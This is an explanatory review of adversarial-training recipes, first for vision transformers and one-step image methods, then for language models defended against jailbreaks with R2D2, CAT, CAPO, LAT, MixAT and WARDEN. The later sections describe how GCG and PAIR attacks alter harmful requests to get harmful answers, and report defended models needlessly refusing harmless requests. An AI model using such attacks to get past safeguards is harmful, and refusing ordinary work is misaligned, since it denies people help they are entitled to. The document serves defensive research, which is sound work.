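A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and uses attention, which lets each patch draw on information from all the others. Convolutional networks such as ResNets combine neighbouring pixels first, which suits photographs. Transformers have no built-in preference for nearby pixels, so ordinary training compensates with heavy data augmentation. The usual recipe combines CutMix with MixUp, which blends two images and their labels; RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and colour changes; and Random Erasing, which blanks out a rectangle. It uses the AdamW optimiser with a weight decay of 0.05.

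Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, used this recipe for adversarial training. Their main network was XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million weights, trained on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. It reached 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.51% for a ResNet-50 of about the same size in an earlier paper. With ordinary training, the transformer had higher clean accuracy than the ResNet-50, 82.0% against 76.0%.

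The robust ResNet-50 was trained without heavy augmentation, so the two networks differed in recipe as well as design. These figures therefore don't necessarily mean that transformers are poorly suited to adversarial training.

To find a better recipe, Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 networks on 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, mostly using XCiT-N12, which has only 3 million weights. They tested all 16 combinations of the four augmentations. The most robust networks used either no augmentations or Random Erasing alone. Both reached 39.22% accuracy under APGD, the first attack in AutoAttack, compared with 35.38% when all four were used. Dropping all four also raised clean accuracy from 56.64% to 66.78%.

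They then made three changes, one after another, to the recipe for XCiT-S12 on the full ImageNet dataset. The table compares the gains in robust accuracy with those in the small experiments.

| Change | Gain on 100 classes (XCiT-N12, APGD) | Gain on ImageNet (XCiT-S12, AutoAttack) | AutoAttack accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise ε gradually at the start | 4.4 points | 0.66 points | 29.36% |
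| Drop the heavy augmentation | 3.8 points | 9.42 points | 38.78% |
| Raise weight decay from 0.05 to 0.5 | 2 to 3 points | 3.00 points | 41.78% |

Together, the changes added 13.08 points and put the transformer 6.3 points ahead of the ResNet-50. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 71.68% to 72.34%.

Each change that helped in the small experiments also helped on ImageNet, but the sizes of the gains differed. Raising ε gradually gave the largest gain of any change on 100 classes and the smallest on ImageNet. The two settings differed in the network, the attack, the amount of data and the number of epochs over which ε was raised (20 on 100 classes, 10 on ImageNet). Random Erasing made no difference to robustness on 100 classes, but adding it to the finished recipe on ImageNet lowered robustness by 1.18 points.

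The gains may also depend on the order of the changes. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that a higher weight decay helped because they had already removed the heavy augmentation, which, like weight decay, limits how closely a network fits its training data. If so, raising weight decay first would have helped less. Testing each change alone and in pairs would have settled this but taken four more ImageNet runs.

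### How augmentation can weaken the training attack

Training on ImageNet is so demanding that researchers often use only one or two attack steps. Debenedetti and colleagues measured how much such a short attack misses. If δ_k is the change found in k steps and δ_O the change found in 200 steps, their measure is

$$d_k=\frac{L(\theta,\,x+\delta_k,\,y)-L(\theta,\,x+\delta_O,\,y)}{L(\theta,\,x+\delta_O,\,y)}$$

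For example, if one step raises the loss to 2.4 and 200 steps raise it to 3.0, d₁ is −0.2, meaning the one-step loss is 20% lower. With the heavy augmentation, one-step attacks on XCiT-S12 fell far short of the 200-step loss throughout training. With the light recipe, they came closer to it than one-step attacks on the ResNet-50 did.

This suggests that the usual recipe failed partly because it weakened the training attack. But the comparison can't separate cause from effect, because the light recipe also changed the weight decay and produced a better network overall.

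The number of attack steps had to change again for a larger network. After one-step training, XCiT-L12, with 104 million weights, reached 43.78% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than the 45.24% of XCiT-M12, which has 46 million. It was also worse under APGD, with 46.14% against 47.58%. Testing only with PGD-10 would not have shown a need for more steps, because the larger network scored slightly higher under that attack, with 52.22% against 51.50%. Training XCiT-L12 with two steps raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 47.60%.

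### The light recipe on other networks

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried the light recipe on three other designs. DeiT is a standard vision transformer trained with the heavy recipe, PoolFormer replaces attention with simple averaging, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. The last two columns give clean accuracy after ordinary training with the same two recipes, where ε does not apply.

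| Network | AutoAttack, usual recipe | AutoAttack, light recipe | Ordinary training, usual recipe | Ordinary training, light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 28.70% | 41.78% | 80.53% | 78.96% |
| DeiT-S | 32.70% | 37.90% | 74.61% | 73.38% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.08% (collapsed) | 44.44% | 79.87% | 77.70% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | 34.08% | 34.72% | 76.84% | 75.74% |

The light recipe improved robustness on all four networks, including the convolutional one, so the problem with heavy augmentation isn't specific to attention. In ordinary training, the light recipe lowered clean accuracy on all four. Choosing the augmentation and weight decay by clean accuracy in ordinary training would therefore have led to the less robust recipe every time.

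PoolFormer's training collapsed at the recipe's weight decay of 0.5, so Debenedetti and colleagues went back to 0.05. The other two changes improved the result by only 0.64 points. Part of a recipe can therefore transfer to a new network even when one of its settings is harmful there.

The light recipe also worked when the budget limited the overall length of the change instead of its largest entry. For changes of length up to 3.0, it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 10.6 points for XCiT-S12, 5.1 for DeiT-S and 3.9 for PoolFormer-M12. ConvNeXt-T again collapsed with the usual recipe but trained well with the light one.

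A small detail can decide whether a copied recipe works on a new architecture. Bai and colleagues reported in 2021 that adversarial training of DeiT-S, a transformer, collapsed with the usual recipe. They fixed this by introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, and the model reached 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Debenedetti and colleagues ran the usual recipe in their own code, training didn't collapse, and the model reached 32.70%. They suspect the difference came from the learning rate, which they raised to its full value over ten epochs instead of five, but they didn't test this separately. If they are right, the original collapse had little to do with the transformer architecture.

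The light recipe kept part of its advantage when Debenedetti and colleagues continued adversarial training on smaller datasets with a budget of 8/255. An XCiT-S12 pre-trained with the light recipe was more robust than one pre-trained with the usual recipe, by 5.5 points on flower species, 2.9 on the everyday objects of Caltech-101, 1.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. They changed the recipe for the two CIFAR datasets, switching to TRADES with a ten-step attack.

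### Conflicting advice for pre-trained transformers

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, gave partly opposite advice in the same year. They took transformers that had already had ordinary training on ImageNet and continued with PGD-10 training on two smaller datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a set of ten ImageNet classes).

| | Debenedetti and colleagues | Mo and colleagues |
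|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Ordinary pre-training on ImageNet |
| Main data and budget | ImageNet, 4/255 | CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, 8/255 |
| MixUp and CutMix | Leave out | Use both |
| RandAugment | Leave out | Leave out |
| Optimiser | AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) |
| Weight decay | 0.5 | 0.0001 |

The weight-decay values aren't directly comparable. AdamW applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, and the two optimisers use very different learning rates.

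The findings on MixUp and CutMix conflict less than they seem to. When Mo and colleagues added both, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.7 points for the standard transformer ViT-B and by 1.6 for Swin-B. They found that RandAugment hurt. It also did worse than MixUp in the results on 100 ImageNet classes, where RandAugment alone gave 37.64%, MixUp alone gave 38.56%, and using neither gave 39.22%.

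The amount of data may explain the rest. A pre-trained transformer can fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 closely, so augmentation can protect it from robust overfitting. Mo and colleagues found that doubling the training length to 80 epochs didn't help and could reduce robustness, which fits this explanation. A network that starts from random weights on more than a million ImageNet images has more trouble fitting the data, and heavy augmentation adds to the difficulty. Neither paper tested this explanation by running both recipes on the same network and data.

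Two of the three transformers that Mo and colleagues tested trained successfully only with gradient clipping, which scales down any weight gradient longer than a set limit, in this case 1. Without it, ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10% accuracy on both datasets, no better than guessing among ten classes, because their gradients grew enormously at the start of training. With clipping, they reached 48.33% and 47.26% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Swin-B gained only 0.4 points, and clipping had almost no effect on convolutional networks. The usual DeiT recipe for ordinary training doesn't use clipping, so anyone who applied it to these small datasets would have run into the same failure.

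Pre-training mattered almost as much, raising AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 16 points on average over training from random weights. Without pre-training, transformers reached only about 30% robust accuracy even on the training images. Pre-training on a much larger collection of 14 million images gave no further gain.

The evidence on the optimiser is weaker, because Mo and colleagues tried only one initial learning rate and one weight decay for AdamW. On CIFAR-10, Swin-B reached 46.89% with SGD and a learning rate cut in steps, 45.20% with AdamW and a cyclic learning rate, and 10% with AdamW and a learning rate cut in steps. With better tuning, AdamW might have matched SGD.

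In their comparison of transformers with convolutional networks, they gave the transformers their new recipe and the convolutional networks the default one, which is the reverse of the problem in the first comparison with XCiT. On Imagenette, a small Swin network scored 71.80% and a ResNet-50 scored 61.00%, but part of that gap could come from the extra tuning. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-50 scored higher even with the default recipe, at 49.02% to 43.98%, so the best choice of network also depends on the data.

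Neither 2022 recipe includes the long delay in raising ε that rescued some pre-trained transformers in the 2025 experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues.

### One-step training on tissue images

*SORA* tests CIFAR-10 settings on PathMNIST, whose 28 × 28 colour images show bowel tissue in nine classes. It evaluates several one-step methods with the settings recommended by each method's inventors, using the same budget of 8/255 and the same network design, PreActResNet-18, on both datasets.

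N-FGSM, which adds wide random noise and then takes a full FGSM step, had worked well on CIFAR-10. On PathMNIST, its PGD-10 accuracy was 18.84%, against 48.73% on CIFAR-10. The authors then varied the noise width and the step size:

| Noise width | Step size | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, PGD-10 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ε (default) | ε (default) | 74.86% | 18.84% | 79.05% | 48.73% |
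| 2ε | 0.75ε | 59.42% | 27.61% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2ε | 0.5ε | 85.16% | 37.08% | 86.57% | 39.84% |
| 2ε | 2ε | 35.94% | 1.15% | Not tested | Not tested |
| ε | ε | 86.04% | 0.82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 3ε | ε | 62.71% | 20.59% | Not tested | Not tested |

Halving the step gained 18.2 points on PathMNIST but lost 8.9 on CIFAR-10. No tested setting was close to the best result on both datasets.

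The PathMNIST network trained with the default settings had 18.84% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 1.90% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. The search for better settings used only PGD-10, so the 37.08% reached with half the step size may also overstate robustness.

PathMNIST isn't an especially hard dataset for adversarial training. PGD-10 training, an older and slower method, reached 50.70% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST and 46.15% on CIFAR-10, with the same number and size of attack steps on both. Even two-step PGD training reached 40.84% on PathMNIST, well above every one-step method.

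It isn't clear which property of the images caused the trouble. The authors point to fine textures, classes that lie close together and uneven class sizes, but they didn't vary these separately. They also changed other parts of the recipe for PathMNIST, lowering the learning rate smoothly from 0.05 instead of raising it to 0.2 and lowering it again, and replacing random crops with random rotations. They write that the new learning-rate schedule improved all results, but it could still have helped some methods more than others.

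Results on a second medical dataset suggest that uneven class sizes are not the whole explanation. TissueMNIST contains greyscale images of kidney cells, and its classes are even more uneven. N-FGSM with default settings still reached 48.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 48.56% from PGD-10 training. The settings transferred successfully, but the budget was only 3/255, and one-step training is less likely to collapse at small budgets.

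### How far to trust the searches on PathMNIST

The authors of *SORA* were promoting a rival method, so it matters how thoroughly they searched on behalf of the others. GradAlign, which penalises gradients that change direction near an image, stayed below 9% at every value they tried:

| PathMNIST accuracy | λ = 0.2 (default) | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 0.78% | 0.19% | 0.54% | 8.65% | 1.81% |
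| Clean | 45.71% | 11.39% | 9.87% | 73.26% | 35.58% |

The authors conclude that the method has limits that tuning can't fix. But they only tried penalty weights λ up to 1.0, half the value that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had used for the larger budget on CIFAR-10, so their search doesn't show whether a larger λ would help. A dataset more prone to collapse might also need a larger λ.

The results for ELLE, which penalises a loss that isn't nearly linear around each image, are also better than the paper describes. A penalty weight of 4,000 is a reasonable compromise between CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST for this network, although according to the paper the weights that work well on the two datasets don't overlap. In the paper's table, raising the weight from 1,000 to 4,000 increased PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 40.52% to 43.08% and lowered it on CIFAR-10 only from 45.10% to 44.27%. However,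 training with ELLE takes about twice as long as with SORA and uses three times the memory.

The search table for AAER probably contains a copying mistake. AAER is N-FGSM with an added penalty on "abnormal" examples, whose loss falls when the attack takes its step. On PathMNIST, the search table lists AAER's default settings at 74.86% clean and 18.84% PGD-10 accuracy, exactly the figures for N-FGSM, but the main results give AAER 81.43% and 23.75% with the same network. If no abnormal examples occur, the penalty is zero and the two methods are the same, which probably explains why their scores also match on TissueMNIST. But their scores differ on PathMNIST in the main results, so the penalty must have been active there.

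Three other AAER rows have identical results, with 32.58% under PGD-10, although one of the penalty's weights ranges from 2.75 to 8.5 across them. That weight should affect training whenever abnormal examples occur, according to the method's formula. The AAER search is therefore poor evidence of how sensitive the method is to its settings. The figures for N-FGSM's default settings are more reliable because they agree with the main results.

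SORA's own settings also affected accuracy much more on one dataset than on another. The SORA paper adjusted two of the three settings on PathMNIST because CIFAR-10 was too easy to show their effect. Across 27 combinations, PGD-10 accuracy ranged from 19.90% to 46.85% on PathMNIST and from 44.87% to 49.59% on CIFAR-10. Raising one constant from its default of 0.02 to 0.05 cut PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 19.90%. That combination also had the highest clean accuracy of the 27, 90.42%, so choosing settings by clean accuracy would have selected it.

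The comparison is fairer on data that was not used to tune SORA. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for PreActResNet-18, with each method's settings carried over from other data or earlier papers.

| Data | SORA | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| TissueMNIST | 47.06% | 48.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 15.38% | 15.77% |
| ImageNet-100 (100 ImageNet classes, one run) | 18.56% | 15.52% |

SORA leads clearly on PathMNIST, but its results here are mixed. Its fixed settings transferred to these three datasets without a collapse, but so did N-FGSM's. Many of the other one-step methods collapsed on TissueMNIST.

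### When the network and the data both change

*SORA* also shows that a recipe's success on a new network can depend on the data. On CIFAR-10, the transformer ViT-Small didn't collapse under any one-step method. Even plain FGSM training reached 21.91% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 22.21% of two-step PGD. This agrees with earlier reports that transformers are less prone to catastrophic overfitting. On PathMNIST, however, the same transformer collapsed under plain FGSM training, with 82.40% accuracy under FGSM and 8.15% under PGD-10. The SORA method reached 25.74% under AutoAttack, and two-step PGD reached 43.09%.

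One-step training on CIFAR-10 with ViT-Small showed no sign of trouble, and neither did multi-step PGD on PathMNIST, but one-step training on PathMNIST failed. The first two tests alone would not have revealed this failure.

Multi-step recipes can fail in a similar way. The authors used TRADES with a penalty weight of 6, as its inventors recommend for CIFAR-10. On PathMNIST, this worked well for PreActResNet-18, which reached 48.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. ResNet-18 differs mainly in where it places the normalisation and activation layers, but every run scored exactly 18.64% on clean images and under every attack. This is the share of images in the most common class, so the network gave the same answer for every image. TRADES rewards constant outputs when its penalty is too strong. A lower weight might have prevented this, but the authors didn't try one. PGD-10 training on the same ResNet-18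 reached 48.41%.

### Separate recipes for clean and adversarial training

In the ImageNet experiments, heavy augmentation and low weight decay helped ordinary training and harmed adversarial training. A single recipe has to compromise between the two. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, instead train one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked ones. Each copy can have its own optimiser, learning rate and augmentation. A third set of weights, θ_g, slowly combines them:

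$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\,\big(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{adv}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here γ acts like the mixing ratio, but it mixes weights instead of training examples. If one weight is 2 in the adversarial copy and 4 in the clean copy, a γ of 0.75 gives a combined value of 2.5, which then enters the running average. The two copies would normally drift apart until averaging them made no sense, so after an initial period the program resets both to θ_g at regular intervals. A three-copy version adds attacks that limit the overall length of the change.

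Wang and colleagues report a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods, on both small and large datasets. The method removes the need for a single compromise recipe, but it doesn't reduce the number of settings. A user has to choose two recipes, the weight γ, when the resets begin and how far apart they are. The interval between resets can depend on the learning rates, since faster-moving copies drift further apart before each reset.

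## Adversarial training of language models

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests, but some altered requests, called jailbreaks, still get a harmful answer. Adversarial training against jailbreaks works much as it does for images. An attack alters a harmful request, and the model learns to refuse the altered version. Most of the settings for image training have a counterpart for text, but there is less evidence on how to choose the text settings.

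### What takes the place of ε

A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Tokens are discrete, so an attack can't change one slightly, the way it can change a pixel's value by 8/255. During training, an attack can search for tokens that work, which takes many trials, or it can alter the embeddings with gradient steps, as PGD alters pixels. It can also alter the hidden activations, the numbers the model's layers compute from the embeddings.

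For images, ε usually limits both the changes used in training and those the attacker may make in the final test. In a language model, an altered embedding usually matches no real token, so someone typing a message couldn't produce it. The radius of the allowed change is therefore only a training setting, and researchers judge it by how well the trained model resists attacks made of words. They also haven't agreed on a unit for the radius. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) sets it relative to the average size of a model's token embeddings. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) uses a radius of 6 for both embeddings and hidden activations.

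The attack is usually designed to make one particular harmful answer likely. Each harmful request in the training data is paired with such an answer and a refusal. Most methods also train on ordinary requests, without applying the attack to them.

| Setting for images | Counterpart for language models | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget ε | Radius around embeddings or activations | 0.05 to 0.3; 6 |
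| Number of attack steps | Gradient steps, or rounds of token search | 10 or 16; 5 |
| Where the attack acts (the pixels) | Embeddings or chosen layers | Layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 |
| Mixing ratio | Share of harmful requests in the training data | 1/8 |

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. For language models, the counterpart of lost clean accuracy is lost usefulness, which includes worse answers and refusals of harmless requests.

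### R2D2 and the search over tokens

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced both a widely used set of harmful requests and a training method called R2D2. The method's training attack is GCG, which adds tokens to a request and uses gradients to propose better ones. Building one attacked request from scratch took 20 minutes on a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests and continues improving them throughout training, an idea it takes from the faster methods for images. Each update works as follows:

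1. Draw 8 requests from the pool and improve each with 5 rounds of GCG against the current model.
2. Compute the loss on these requests and on ordinary ones, and update the weights.
3. After every 50 updates, restart a random 20% of the pool.

The loss has three terms:

$$-\log\big(1-p(h\mid\tilde x)\big)\;-\;\log p(r\mid\tilde x)\;-\;\log p(a\mid u)$$

Here p is the probability the model assigns to an answer, x̃ is the attacked request, h the harmful answer and r the refusal. The last term preserves usefulness by training on ordinary requests u with their answers a. Over 500 updates, each place in the pool gets about 111 rounds of GCG on average, interrupted by restarts.

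GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models at the time. R2D2's adversarial training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. *HarmBench* suggests that adversarial training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

### Continuous adversarial training

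Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the token search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), minimises

$$-\tfrac12\log p(r\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\tfrac12\log p(h\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p(a\mid u)$$

The attack chooses δ to make the harmful answer h as likely as possible while changing each token's embedding by no more than the radius. Seven of every eight training examples are ordinary requests.

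R2D2's term for the harmful answer pushes down the answer's log-probability, log p, with a strength of p/(1 − p), which falls to about 0.01 once p is 1%. CAT's term pushes equally hard however small p gets. Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT's term tended to dominate training and led models to refuse ordinary requests, so they added a cutoff, usually at a log-probability of −5 (a probability of 0.7%). When they tried R2D2's term instead, they couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful, so a loss that works with one training attack may fail with another.

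They also introduced CAPO, which doesn't need ordinary requests in its training data. It sets a target for how far the model's preference for refusing should move from its original level, and penalises deviations from that target. The target is 1/(2β), so a smaller β means a larger shift. Phi-3-Mini stayed more useful after training with CAPO than with CAT, answering 90% of a set of harmless requests compared with 65%.

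CAT takes much less computation than R2D2, but the size of the saving is uncertain. Xhonneux and colleagues counted about 700 times as many forward and backward passes for R2D2 as for CAT. Their count assumes that R2D2 makes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked requests each, while *HarmBench* gives 500 updates with 8 each. With the *HarmBench* figures, the ratio would be about 45.

### Steps and radius in CAPO

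The table shows how CAPO with different numbers of attack steps changed Gemma-2B, a small open model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and ARC-Easy is a multiple-choice test of school science.

| Training | GCG success rate | MMLU | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 38.9% | 71.4% |
| CAPO's loss without an attack | 67.5% | 38.8% | 80.8% |
| CAPO with 1 attack step | 7.5% | 36.4% | 66.8% |
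| CAPO with 10 attack steps | 17.5% | 37.5% | 68.8% |

Nearly all the robustness came from the attack, but one attack step worked about as well as ten. The 10-point difference between them is only four of the 40 harmful requests in the test. One-step training did not collapse as it has on images, although the experiment covered only one small model and one test attack.

Xhonneux and colleagues give contradictory accounts of how the radius affects Gemma. In the main text, they write that a larger radius makes the model more robust and less useful. In the appendix, they report the opposite. As the radius rises from 0.0125 to 0.1, the MMLU score rises from 0 to about 39%, while GCG's loss falls from 14.9 to almost 0, which means the attack succeeds more easily. In both accounts, changing the radius can take a model from robust but useless to useful but vulnerable. The paper also gives two radii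 for CAT on Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, 0.1 in the text and 0.3 in the list of settings.

Testing with an embedding attack could save computation during tuning. Across several models, its loss correlated with GCG's loss at 0.99. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a correlation this high across only four models, so the result is weak support for using the embedding attack to choose between similar settings.

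### Needless refusal

At first, R2D2 seemed to make models only slightly less useful. A model trained with it scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues then wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful training requests, and the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. The model had partly learned to refuse requests because of their style. For example, it refused "Tell me a story" but answered when the same request began with "Could you please".

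Standard tests can miss this problem because they often leave out the chat template, the formatting that a chat program adds around each message. With the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions. CAT had the same problem with Zephyr-7B, which refused 217 questions after training, while Mistral-7B refused 20. Neither model had refused any before CAT training.

Refusal rates can miss garbled answers. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) found in *AnchorRep* that a defence called Circuit Breakers made 77% of Llama-3's answers to harmless requests incoherent. A refusal detector would count many of these answers as compliance.

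### Perturbing hidden layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters hidden activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that these represent more abstract features than embeddings do, so training there might remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly. The attack chooses δ to minimise

$$-\log p(h\mid f(x)+\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-p(r\mid f(x)+\delta)\big)$$

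where f(x) stands for the activations. The model then trains on the same loss with h and r exchanged. The attack changes only the activations that belong to the request, not those of the answer.

Attacking several layers usually worked better than attacking one, and the researchers used four evenly spaced layers. Each layer has its own limit, so adding a layer strengthens the attack even if the radius stays the same. The researchers searched for the radius separately in every experiment.

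Developers also have to choose how to keep the model useful. They can train it on good answers to ordinary requests, or penalise differences between its predictions on those requests and the original model's, measured by KL divergence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the KL penalty generally worked better, perhaps because the example answers may be worse than those a capable model would write.

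On Llama-3-8B with the KL penalty, combining LAT with embedding attacks reduced PAIR's success rate from 14.3% under ordinary refusal training to 3.3%, and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%. The MMLU score fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. On Llama-2, the combination used about 1/36 as many GPU hours as R2D2. An attempt to combine LAT with R2D2 made training unstable.

### MixAT and the choice of test

*MixAT* (2025) responds to the weakness of embedding-based training against rewritten requests. It starts some of its attacks from a persuasive paraphrase of the harmful request and then alters the paraphrase's embeddings. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases, the allowed inputs are

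$$\{\,x'+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

For each batch, the program uses paraphrases with probability α and the original requests otherwise. The attack alters the embeddings in both cases, so α is not a mixing ratio in the sense used for images. A variant called DualAT alternates between unaltered paraphrases and embedding attacks on the original requests.

*MixAT* counts a model as defeated on a request if any of seven tests gets a harmful answer, much as AutoAttack does for images. The tests range from the plain request to the GCG and PAIR attacks. The table shows results for Zephyr-7B, except for R2D2, whose results are for a closely related model. XSTest contains harmless requests that sound risky.

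| Training | GCG success | PAIR success | At least one success | MMLU | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 56.2% | 98.8% |
| R2D2, released model | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 56.1% | 33.6% |
| CAT, released model | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| CAT, retrained | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT with KL penalty, retrained | 45.0% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 55.4% | 93.2% |
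| LAT with example answers, retrained | 20.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 22.9% | 38.4% |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 56.4% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | 10.0% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 56.1% | 47.2% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 55.8% | 74.0% |

Altering the embeddings of paraphrases worked better than alternating between the two kinds of attack and caused fewer needless refusals. But the advantage depends on the model. Llama-3-8B answered 98.0% of XSTest requests before MixAT training and 40.0% after.

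The LAT results show how badly a method can do with unsuitable settings. With example answers, the retrained Zephyr model fell to the level of guessing on MMLU, which has four options per question. LAT might still work on Zephyr with a different radius, since its inventors searched for a new one in each experiment. Even on Llama-3-8B, a retrained LAT model failed at least one test on 67.5% of requests, compared with 40.0% for the released model.

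The test set-up can also reverse the ranking of two defences. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that the PAIR attack succeeded 10% of the time against CAT on Zephyr and 40% against R2D2 (60% in their table). *MixAT* reports 42.5% for the released CAT model and 7.5% for R2D2. Both papers used 40 requests, so one success changes the rate by 2.5 points, but gaps this large are unlikely to be chance. The chat template is a possible cause, because R2D2's behaviour depends heavily on it. PAIR's results can also change with the language model that rewrites the prompts.

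### WARDEN and the weight of hard examples

The methods so far average the loss over all attacked requests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give more weight to the requests with the highest loss. Their method, WARDEN, leaves the attack alone and replaces the average over a batch of B losses L_i with

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big\{\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big)\Big\}$$

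Each request then has a weight proportional to exp(L_i/(λ + κ)). If three requests have a loss of 1 and a fourth has a loss of 3, the fourth gets 33% of the weight when λ + κ is 5, slightly more than an equal share, and 95% when λ + κ is 0.5. The constant κ keeps the calculation stable. The setting ρ limits how far the weights can move from equal shares. The paper calls it ε, but it is unrelated to the size of the perturbation.

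On Mistral-7B with CAPO, the average attack success rate over four tests was lowest when ρ was about 0.1 and rose again at larger values, probably because a few requests then dominated training. How λ was set mattered more. Solving for the best λ at every update gave a success rate of 20.6%. Learning it gradually gave 36.9%, and fixing it at 5 gave 53.6%, which is worse than plain CAPO's 44.1%.

The best ρ also varied between models. For the version of WARDEN that adds a learned λ to CAT, Zhang and colleagues chose 0.05 for Zephyr, 0.3 for Mistral, 0.55 for Llama-3 and 0.8 for Llama-2.

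Some of the gains in robustness came with more refusals of harmless requests. With a learned λ, WARDEN lowered the average attack success rate on Llama-3 from 6.25% to 0%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%. On Zephyr with CAPO and λ solved at every update, the attack success rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, and the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. The four tests also leave out PAIR, which had exposed a weakness of CAT. Attacks on the released CAT model for Zephyr succeed 5% of the time on average in these four tests, but at least one of MixAT's seven tests defeated it on 70% of requests.

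### Does one radius work for every model?

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a theoretical reason why training on embedding attacks helps against attacks made of words. They studied a simplified transformer on linear regression and proved an upper limit on its error under attack. The radius ε appears in this limit only in the denominator σ⁴ + ε⁴, so a larger radius lowers the limit. Here σ is the smallest singular value of the embedding matrix (the least that the matrix stretches any direction). The result doesn't account for lost usefulness, so it doesn't show when to stop increasing the radius.

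Fu and Wang also used CAT to train six models, all with a radius of 0.05. Usefulness in the next table is the share of comparisons in which a judging model preferred the trained model's answer to an older reference model's, adjusted for answer length.

| Model | Usefulness before | Usefulness after | GCG success before | GCG success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 15.8% | 74.6% | 7.4% |
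| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0% | 45.7% | 11.2% | 3.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9% | 36.7% | 84.6% | 12.6% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0% | 41.8% | 41.8% | 18.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7% | 67.5% | 41.0% | 23.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1% | 77.1% | 71.2% | 20.6% |

The three models that lost the most usefulness also ended with the lowest success rates. The same radius seems to have made training too strong for some models and too weak for others. But the radius can't be the only cause, since Xhonneux and colleagues also used a radius of 0.05 for Mistral, and their version remained fairly useful. The two groups used different versions of Mistral and trained different parts of the network.

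Fu and Wang then added a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix. Usefulness rose to 65.1% for Vicuna and 29.1% for Mistral, but fell to 29.7% for Llama-3.1. At the same time, they reduced the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could explain much of the improvement. Changing the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect.

Merzouk and colleagues present the best case for reusing settings. They chose the radius and layers for LAT on Qwen3-8B, then reused them on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Their training data are 66 statements about undesirable personality traits, such as "I insult people", and include neither harmful nor ordinary requests. The attack pushes the model towards agreeing with the statements, and training teaches it to disagree. On Qwen, a larger radius lowered attack success, but increases beyond 1 helped little, so their radius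 of 6 lies on a plateau. Single-layer attacks worked best between layers 8 and 16, while attacking the embeddings and four layers together needed the fewest training steps.

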